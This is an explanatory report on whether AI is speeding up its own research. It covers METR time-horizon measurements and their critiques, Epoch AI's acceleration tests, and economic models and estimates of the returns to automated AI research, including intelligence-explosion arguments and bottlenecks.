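| What they judged | Growth of a capability index, including unreleased models | The whole research process, growth of an internal index, and human involvement in code changes | Quality and frequency of Gemini 4 releases |
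| Conclusion | About twice as fast | No significant speed-up | Self-improvement was a major factor |

The 88% figure is consistent with METR's findings because it measures how often people are involved. A person who spends five minutes steering an agent through what used to be a day's work is involved but still works much faster. METR also found people involved in all the most important work at Anthropic.

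The two indexes are closer to being comparable, since each measures how quickly capabilities rose, and they suggest that the laboratories differ. Anthropic may have made better use of its agents. It may also have started from a lower point, or Google's index may have missed progress that Anthropic's would have detected. Without both sets of underlying scores, outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers falls between the two, as one would expect if some companies had accelerated and others had not.

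Google's two statements conflict less than they seem to. Improvements to AI become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a laboratory needs increasing research effort to keep the same pace. AI could be a major factor in Google's progress by providing much of that extra effort, which would prevent a slowdown without producing any acceleration. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about a slightly later period, and about how often Google released models, which a company can increase by splitting the same progress into smaller releases.

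Google also had different incentives on the two occasions. A finding of rapid acceleration in a safety report could lead to demands for stricter precautions, while a newspaper interview during a run of new products is a chance to impress customers and recruits. The October report deserves more weight because its finding covers the whole research process and includes numbers, whereas the interview includes no measurement of how much self-improvement contributed.

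### Better measures

Chan and colleagues propose measurements that companies could use to track the automation of AI research. Several would help distinguish the degrees of self-improvement. Records of how researchers spend their time would show whether they still write code, mostly check what agents have done, or mostly decide what to study. A log of AI's part in high-stakes decisions would give early evidence if agents began to choose the direction of research.

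Another proposed measure is the capital share, the part of research spending that pays for things such as computing power instead of people. If agents were replacing researchers, this share should rise while the number of researchers stayed level or fell. But the share would also rise if chips became more expensive or a company trained a larger model, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. They also suggest measuring safety research separately from capabilities research, because an overall speed-up could hide a growing gap between the two.

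In a November follow-up to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI divided its evidence into inputs (such as agent use), the research process, and outputs. But it counted lines of code and numbers of experiments as outputs, alongside its own capability index. Only the index comes close to measuring what the research achieved, because a thousand experiments can use up resources and lead nowhere.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report these numbers to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals, because some of them would be useful to competitors. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that the early laws requiring AI companies to disclose information do not focus on these measures.

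## How fast measured capabilities have grown

Anyone with access to a released model can test it without relying on its developer's records. The best-known measure from such tests is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because a benchmark score alone gives little idea of what a model could do in the real world.

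### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. The AI attempts each task six times.

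METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at Berkeley, give the formula in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

- p is the model's chance of completing the task.
- t is the time the task takes a person, here in minutes.
- α sets the model's general level. A higher α means more success at every length.
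- β is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles.

When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.7. Its horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes, and the curve gives these chances at other lengths:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 20% |
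| 17 hours | 6% |

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the model has an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

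METR's long tasks are like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour.

### The November 2026 update

On METR's original tasks, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about 10-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate. The update also added much longer tasks, and public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers.

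| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| March 2025 | Best model | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, new tasks | Up to 27 hours |

Comparing two rows of this table can be misleading. Going from 12 to 27 hours in nine months would mean a doubling time of almost eight months, slower than the old trend. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

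A single estimate can mislead even a specialist. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. But METR's November figure, though measured on different tasks, was close to her original forecast.

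Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But their test designs are improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Three or four grades like these are too few to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

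### From a day's work to a year's

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the 27-hour horizon. Reaching it would take 6.2 doublings.

| Horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

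Counting from November 2026, models would reach a year-long horizon in autumn 2028 at the recent pace, or in mid-2030 at the old one.

These dates depend on the doubling time staying constant. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one was 10% shorter than the one before, a year-long horizon would arrive in 17 months instead of 22. If each later one was 10% longer, it would arrive in 29 months.

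It is also unclear what a year-long horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. In a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), a main author of the original paper asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. METR could not answer this from its data because it had no tasks in which a model works with a person over several exchanges.

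Measuring a year-long horizon directly would be very expensive. If four people each spent 2,000 hours on one task at $50 to $100 an hour, METR would pay them $400,000 to $800,000 in total, and it would need many such tasks. Without these measurements, any estimate of a year-long horizon would be an extrapolation from shorter tasks.

Employers also care how much they lose when a model fails. A model that completes half of its one-hour tasks can be useful, because someone can throw away the failures and try again. A company would be much less willing to wait for a large project with an even chance of failing.

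Beyond a year, the measure may stop being useful for a different reason. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, suggests that people can break even very complex problems into pieces that take a year or less. A model with a year-long horizon might then be able to do anything a person could do in the same field, provided that someone, or the AI itself, divided up the problem well and fit the results together.

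### Whether progress has sped up

The fall from seven months to 3.6 suggests progress has accelerated, but METR's task set also changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures, using data from 2023 to early 2026.

| Measure | Material | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Software tasks, ranked by human time | Yes |
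| Mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Coding problems with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record, then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. This is a better test than seeing which curve best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly.

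On the three measures where progress sped up, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so on that measure straight lines mean exponential growth, at a faster rate for reasoning models. Several curves with growth that keeps accelerating predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

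Evidence of acceleration comes mainly from programming and mathematics. Companies trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which needs a clear signal of success. A program can run code or check the answer to a calculation thousands of times an hour. But finding out whether someone chose a good research topic may take months, and experts may disagree about the result.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, even though the benchmark tests programming and a computer can score it, so easy checking does not guarantee faster progress. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies had not trained models to work with only five attempts and no tools. If so, the acceleration is even narrower than "programming and mathematics" implies. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

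### Unrealistic tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. Witkin lists the differences in *Against the METR graph*, drawing largely on METR's original paper. In METR's tasks, a program can score the answer, nobody else is competing or cooperating, mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and nothing changes unless the AI changes it. METR also rated its tasks for messiness, and no model completed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But the analysis only covered models released by early 2025, so the figure does not describe what models can do now.

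METR's main reply is that horizons have grown in other fields too. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons doubled every two to six months across benchmarks in software, science questions and mathematics competitions. But horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, and the January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

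A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings. If the horizon for computer use doubled every 3.6 months, it would be only about two years behind software. The reply is fairly strong for fields where the horizon keeps growing quickly, but much weaker for work that depends on judgement, where nobody has established a trend.

Naam's comparison with real work inside AI companies is more troubling. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that its models complete with 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Naam calculates that the extrapolated horizon had reached 26.7 hours by September, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

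The ratios probably exaggerate how far METR's own measurements are from reality. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch index. METR's 27 hours in November was for 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter. The slow growth is harder to dismiss, because extrapolations of METR's trend depend on the growth rate. But five months is a short time, and employees may give better models harder requests, which would hide some of the improvement.

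### Few people, and few long tasks

METR's human completion times come from a small group of people. Witkin calculates that METR had about three successful attempts per task for the largest part of its original task set. METR found many of these people through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. They knew little about the projects they worked on. When METR compared them with its own engineers on problems from METR's software, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

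METR can answer that errors of this kind need not affect the trend. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would be the same. The extrapolation to a working year would then need 2.3 more doublings, which would take about eight months at the recent pace.

Witkin replies that the errors are probably not the same at every length. Short tasks take everyone a similar time, but someone who knows the subject may finish a long one much faster. Suppose METR has timed one-hour tasks correctly, but the tasks it timed at 16 hours really take four. An apparent rise from one-hour to 16-hour tasks would then be two doublings instead of four. An apparent doubling time of 3.5 months would really be seven, and the acceleration would disappear.

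In January, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The check could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

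Growth also sped up on Epoch AI's own index and its mathematics index, neither of which uses human completion times. This is better evidence against Witkin's explanation. Mistimed long tasks might exaggerate the acceleration in METR's data, but they are unlikely to have created all of it.

### Success half the time

Many employers could not use an AI that failed half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons. In the earlier example, the 80% horizon was 16 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about 40 seconds.

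METR cannot check a figure like that. The January note estimates that doing so would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But these two horizons are not independent evidence, because both come from the same fitted curve. If the curve's slope, β, is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must have the same doubling time. According to the policymakers' explainer, the acceleration in 2024 is less clear at 80%. The reliability objection is therefore strongest against using the 50% horizon to decide which jobs AI can take over, and is weaker evidence that progress has been slow.

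### An exponential in which unit?

A model with a ten-hour time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a five-hour horizon. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was seven hours longer than Opus 4.5's. If each additional hour represented the same amount of progress, AI would have advanced more between those two models than in its entire history before them. If each doubling represented the same amount of progress instead, METR's chart would show linear growth.

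Nguyen and Fithian found that doubling the time a task takes humans does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI models. For the models they studied, difficulty hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the horizon's rapid growth in that period may have required little improvement in the models. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the effect cannot explain the horizon's doublings since then. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

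In an extreme case, the horizon can grow enormously while a model changes only modestly. Suppose a model's success hardly depends on task length, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Its horizon is 2^5, or 32, minutes. If β falls to 0.05, the horizon rises to 2^10 minutes, or about 17 hours, but the chance of completing a one-hour task rises only from 48% to 55%. As β approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit.

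This weakens an argument for expecting faster-than-exponential growth. According to the January note, there is a good argument that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because AGI could do tasks of any length and so would have an infinite horizon. That may be true, but the horizon could grow that fast without equally explosive growth in anything else. The argument also doesn't establish when the faster growth would begin.

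The trend can still help predict dates whichever unit we choose. If models will be able to do month-long software tasks by late 2027, that is true whether we measure their progress in hours or in doublings. The unit matters more when someone calls the growth explosive and infers that its effects on science or employment will be too.

### Exponential or faster

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the growth in the time horizon from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. It has seen no sign of a slowdown since. Over the whole period since 2019, the time horizon has grown faster than exponentially, because its doubling time has fallen.

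But a single fall in the doubling time, around when reasoning models arrived, could explain nearly all of this. In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time would keep falling. METR estimates that there has been a further acceleration since October 2025, probably driven mostly by AI, but its estimate covers only Anthropic. Current data are therefore not enough to tell whether the doubling time is still falling.

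Another year of measurements might not show whether the doubling time is shrinking. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours by November 2027. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would reach about 390 hours. METR's estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so METR could not reliably distinguish these two cases. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, the horizon would reach about 820 hours, a difference large enough to notice if METR had enough tasks of that length.

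## The argument that self-improvement would feed on itself

Measurements cannot yet show whether the doubling time of AI capabilities will keep shrinking. The main reason to expect that it will is a theoretical argument first made decades before any AI system could contribute to research.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The classic version of this argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. He imagined a machine far better than any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could build a successor better than itself. Good thought this would certainly set off an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything else after building the first such machine.

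The argument, which Gizmodo calls a "simple and elegant proof", has a gap. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, that machine designs one 5% better than itself, and each later improvement is half as large as the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none is as much as 22% better than the first. An explosion also requires the improvements to stay large enough and come quickly enough.

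In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", recasts Good's argument in terms of reinvestment. An AI puts its intellectual work into improving AI, and the central question is how much extra intellectual work each investment returns, because the result depends on it. In the same way, a saver's eventual wealth depends heavily on whether the interest rate rises or falls as the balance grows.

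Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, use the word only to mean that the process acts on itself. The self need not be a mind or even a single system, so a series of models that each helped to build the next would qualify.

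### Four premises

The modern argument has four premises:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. More research makes better AI.
3. Better AI adds more research than the next improvement costs.
4. Nothing else runs short.

If all four premises are true, each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Good started with a machine far more intelligent than any human, but the premises do not require one. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI no better than human researchers could still speed up research, because a company could run many copies of it at high speed.

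By late 2026, AI agents were writing code and running experiments for AI research, while people chose what to study. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that even partial automation can speed up progress. Good defined his machine as one that surpasses people at everything, so it could do all of AI research, but the definition is no evidence that anyone will build such a machine.

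There is good evidence that research improves AI. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade. Most of this drop came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. This strengthens the argument, because extra researchers can produce small changes more reliably than breakthroughs.

It is harder to judge how much research the next improvement will take. Suppose an improvement doubles the amount of research that AI can do each month. If the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will arrive in 25% less time. If it takes three times as much, it will take 50% longer, even though the AI doing the research is better. Both sides agree that improvements get harder to find, but they disagree about how quickly.

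The assumption that nothing else runs short is the easiest to doubt, because researchers need computing power for their experiments, not just ideas. It helps to work out what would happen without a shortage first, and then ask how much one would matter.

### A model of the feedback

Economists already had a way to describe how research gets harder. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adapts a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant that only affects the units, the model is:

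dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R^λ

- S is the quality of AI software, meaning how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power.
- dS/dt is how fast S is rising.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- β, the Greek letter beta, measures how much harder ideas get. With β = 0.5, once software is four times as good, the same effort produces half the percentage growth.
- λ, the Greek letter lambda, measures how well effort adds up. With λ = 0.75, twice as many researchers make 1.68 times as much progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

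While people do the research, research effort (R) rises only if companies hire more researchers or make them more productive. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R rises in proportion to S. Each doubling of S then doubles R, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but also makes ideas harder to find, which multiplies it by 2^(−β). Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 2^(λ−β).

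Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. On fixed hardware, progress slows if r is below 1, is exponential if r is 1, and is faster than exponential if r is above 1. In the table, the first doubling always takes 12 months.

| λ | β | r | First five doublings, in months | Time to 32-fold | Time to 1,024-fold |
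|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1, 6.0 | 3.6 years | 5.2 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2, 24.0 | 7.3 years | 24.6 years |

When r is 1.5 in this example, software quality would double infinitely many times in about 75 months, and so become infinite. Genewein and colleagues trace the idea that AI could improve itself along such a curve to Ray Solomonoff, who discussed it in 1985.

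### What r does not settle

An r above 1 does not make growth explosive straight away. When r is 1.5 in the table, the first three doublings take about 31 months, compared with 36 months for exponential growth. The speed-up can be even slower at the same r. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, for example, the doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months.

An r below 1 does not rule out dramatic progress either. In the table, the first doubling takes a year, but a company that had just automated all its research might have the equivalent of far more researchers than before. If that cut the first doubling to one month, software with an r of 0.67 would still become 1,024 times better in about two years, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

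The model also assumes that software twice as good does twice as much research. The increase could be smaller if people still do some of the work, since better software does not speed them up. Even with an r of 1.2, growth would slow if each doubling of software quality raised research effort by only 70%. But the increase could also be larger, because a more efficient training method can produce a more capable AI as well as more copies of the old one, and a few good researchers may be worth more than many poor ones.

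Finally, S measures efficiency, but people care about capability. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that each equal step in capability takes exponentially more computing power, or an equivalent gain in software efficiency. If every doubling of S adds one such step and r is 1.5, the first three steps would take 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months, so capability would still accelerate, though much less sharply than S.

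### Estimates from software and the wider economy

Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing two growth rates. When people do the research and their total effort grows steadily, the model predicts that software efficiency will eventually double r times for each doubling of effort. If effort doubles every 24 months and efficiency every 18 months, r is 24/18, or about 1.33.

Epoch AI's best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how many rating points each improvement adds. Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time needed for the same gain, and measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 1.12, so the true value could be above or below 1.

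Epoch AI had much less data for other kinds of software. It looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). For each field, it had only a single average rate of progress and the number of people publishing relevant work. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but not statistically significantly so in any of them.

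Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight because the data are better. But two of the other fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning, are branches of AI, and what holds for a chess program may not hold for software that has to learn almost everything else. The computer vision data measure how little computing power it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure how few examples a system needs. Neither measures how much research a finished system can do on a given set of chips, which is what the model requires.

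Software seems unusually responsive to research. For the US economy as a whole, Epoch AI cites an earlier estimate of 0.32, and got 0.25 when it repeated the work. At those values, doubling the total research effort raises productivity by only about 19% to 25%. That is far too low to support an argument for explosive growth based on ordinary economic research, but software is close enough to the threshold for the details to matter.

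### Forethought's estimate and a much lower one

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published the most developed case for an r above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that software improvements alone could start an explosion, without any new chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then tried to estimate its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

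They started with an estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision from Epoch AI's work. They raised it because better training methods also make each copy of a model more capable, then lowered it because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which researchers on fixed hardware would not have. Their median for r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They assumed r was equally likely to fall anywhere in this range on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 58% chance that r starts above 1.

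Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. These figures depend on judgements about several uncertain quantities, including how much the first fully automated systems would speed up research. The adjustments to the computer vision estimate are partly guesswork, so the wide range for r is probably the most trustworthy part of the analysis.

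*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a newer paper, gives a much less favourable result. It uses growth rates of about 3.7-fold a year for computing power, 2.3-fold for research labour and threefold for software efficiency, which are meant to approximate those at an AI laboratory. If computing power makes up two-thirds of the research input and labour one-third, r is about 0.96. But on fixed hardware only the labour would grow, which cuts the effective returns by a factor of three, to about 0.3.

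| Evidence | Estimate of r | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83, standard error 0.15 | Covers one narrow program |
| Four other fields of software | Medians above 1 | One average growth rate for each field |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2, range 0.4 to 3.6 | Adjustments rest on judgement |
| Laboratory growth rates | About 0.96, or 0.3 after allowing for fixed hardware | Sensitive to computing power's share of the input |
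| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Covers research of every kind |

Most of the difference between 1.2 and 0.3 comes from different assumptions about how much progress researchers could make without more computing power. Davidson and Houlden also allowed for fixed hardware, but they reduced their estimate far less. The 0.3 figure is too low if a much larger research staff could learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, and 1.2 is too high if large experiments are unavoidable. This is hard to settle from past data because companies increased staff and computing power at the same time.

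*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes ways to separate the two. A company could randomly assign different computing budgets to research teams and compare their progress. Researchers could also measure how much past software improvement came from better training data rather than better algorithms. If much of it came from data that human experts wrote, automating the researchers would speed up progress less than the model implies. Any of these results would make the debate less dependent on extrapolating a model of human research to conditions nobody has observed.

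### Why r may fall

The table of doublings treats r as constant, although it would probably decline. A constant β already makes each idea harder to find than the last, but it puts no ceiling on software quality, and real software must have one. A chess program cannot play better than perfectly, and any given task requires some minimum amount of computation. Near that minimum, doubling the research effort would achieve almost nothing, so r would be close to zero.

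Davidson and Houlden include such a decline in their model. Suppose, for example, that λ − β starts at 0.25, as in the fastest case in the table, but shrinks by 0.05 after every doubling because the remaining improvements get harder. The doubling time would fall from 12 months to about seven by the sixth and seventh doublings, then rise again. The twelfth doubling would take 12 months, and every later one longer.

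Progress would be faster than exponential for the first six doublings, and by the time the doubling time returned to 12 months, software would be about 2,000 times better than at the start. Whether that counts as an intelligence explosion is partly a matter of taste. Genewein and colleagues expect any such process to follow an S-shaped curve, because finite systems run into limits. They think nobody knows where those limits are for automated AI research. If r starts above 1, growth would therefore accelerate for a while, but the total improvement depends just as much on how far away the limits are.

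### Loops through data, cooperation and chips

AI can improve itself through several loops. Genewein and colleagues compare three of them to the ways human abilities developed. In the "genetic" loop, AI designs better algorithms, model architectures or chips. Human genes change slowly, but an AI can alter its own code within minutes, so this loop could matter far more for AI than it did for humans.

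Their "memetic" loop works through data, much as human culture improves when each generation inherits the books and tools of the last. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself and learning from the games, while its design stayed the same. Language models can likewise use a lot of computing power to solve a hard problem, and developers can then train the next model on the solutions so that it solves similar problems with less computation.

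The "cooperative" loop depends on the division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming, even with plenty of physics books. Specialised AI agents might similarly free up resources for more agents and further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues consider the importance of this loop very uncertain. Today's groups of agents are mostly generalists working in parallel, so the gains tend to come from having more workers rather than from specialisation.

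Chips add another kind of feedback, with longer delays. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes loops that run through software alone, through software and chip design, and through the whole process including chip production. A laboratory can deploy better software within weeks, but a new chip design takes months to manufacture, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Genewein and colleagues expect a limit to how much AI can speed up this kind of physical work.

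These loops lower the value of r needed for acceleration, however slow they are. Research effort depends on both the number of chips and the quality of the software running on them. If computing power doubled every time software quality did, research effort would quadruple each time, and growth would speed up with any r above 0.5. Stockfish's 0.83 would be enough if computing power doubled once for every four doublings of software quality. For this reason, Epoch AI thinks accelerating growth is likely if companies can automate research and increase their computing power at the same time, though it sees no strong evidence that software alone could cause it.

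Computing power can also grow without AI's contribution. If r is 0.67 and hardware is fixed, software progress keeps slowing down. But if companies double their computing power every year by buying more chips, software in the model settles at two doublings a year. This exponential growth continues as long as computing power keeps doubling every year.

### Other routes beyond AGI

AI could also pass the human level without this feedback loop. Genewein's November 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute, *What comes after AGI?*, describes four routes to superintelligence: larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement. The longer report by Genewein and colleagues treats these routes as compatible, so progress could come from several at once. The report sets a high standard for superintelligence, requiring a system to be more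 capable than large organisations of people.

Scaling could produce that result even if r were far below 1. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of copies of a human-level AI, running at many times human speed, would amount to superintelligence, even if the quality of the AI's thinking never improved. They estimate that effective computing power (the amount after allowing for better software) already grows about tenfold each year. This figure is the product of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for larger investments and 3 for more efficient algorithms, rounded down.

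That rate would give a 10-billion-fold increase over ten years. Genewein and colleagues do not assume it will last, and they work out a more cautious case in which investment stops growing and the computing cost of a given task falls fourfold a year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", by analogy with factories that made manufactured goods cheap and interchangeable. Almost anyone could then afford abilities that only a few laboratories can afford now, even if the best AI never became more capable.

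New paradigms are much harder to forecast because nobody can predict when someone will have a new idea. Coordination is easier to study because researchers can already vary the number of agents and how they share work. A human organisation needs layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only a few others at a time, whereas an AI chief executive might communicate directly with every worker. But workers that are near-identical copies may share blind spots. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much such a group gains over a single system with the same computing power.

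They are similarly cautious about recursive self-improvement. They write that it might fizzle out quickly, perhaps because laboratories cannot judge research results as fast as AI produces them, or it might continue but use resources at a rapidly growing rate. They reject only the confident prediction that acceleration will not happen. The estimates of r do not support that prediction either.

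## What could hold self-improvement back

The argument for accelerating self-improvement assumes that nothing else runs short once AI does the research. A shortage could prevent acceleration, so that doubling times never shrink. It could also cap the pace of progress or merely delay the acceleration. A cap at twice today's pace would rule out an intelligence explosion, but a cap at a thousand times today's pace would not.

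### The work that stays slow

If 90% of research work becomes 100 times faster and the other 10% does not change, research as a whole becomes about nine times faster. A project that used to take 100 days would take 10.9 days, with 0.9 for the faster part and ten for the rest. Even if AI did the faster part instantly, the project would still take ten days. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

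| Share of work that stays slow | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Ceiling, however fast the rest becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 50 times | 100 times |
| None | 100 times | None |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last part of the work. Automating the first 90% makes research nine times faster, and automating the next 9% makes it more than five times faster again. These figures hold only if every project needs the same proportion of slow work. A laboratory would presumably favour projects that need less of it, which would ease the limit somewhat.

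The ceiling can also rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better AI as both getting more work out of each chip on tasks AI can already do and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Greater efficiency alone could speed up research only as far as the ceiling. But if the human-only share started at 10% and fell by a fifth each time AI technology doubled, it would be about 3.3% after five doublings, and the ceiling would rise from a 10-fold speedup to about 30-fold. Partial automation therefore limits the speed of research at any given moment, but if AI keeps taking over more of the work, that limit only delays an acceleration.

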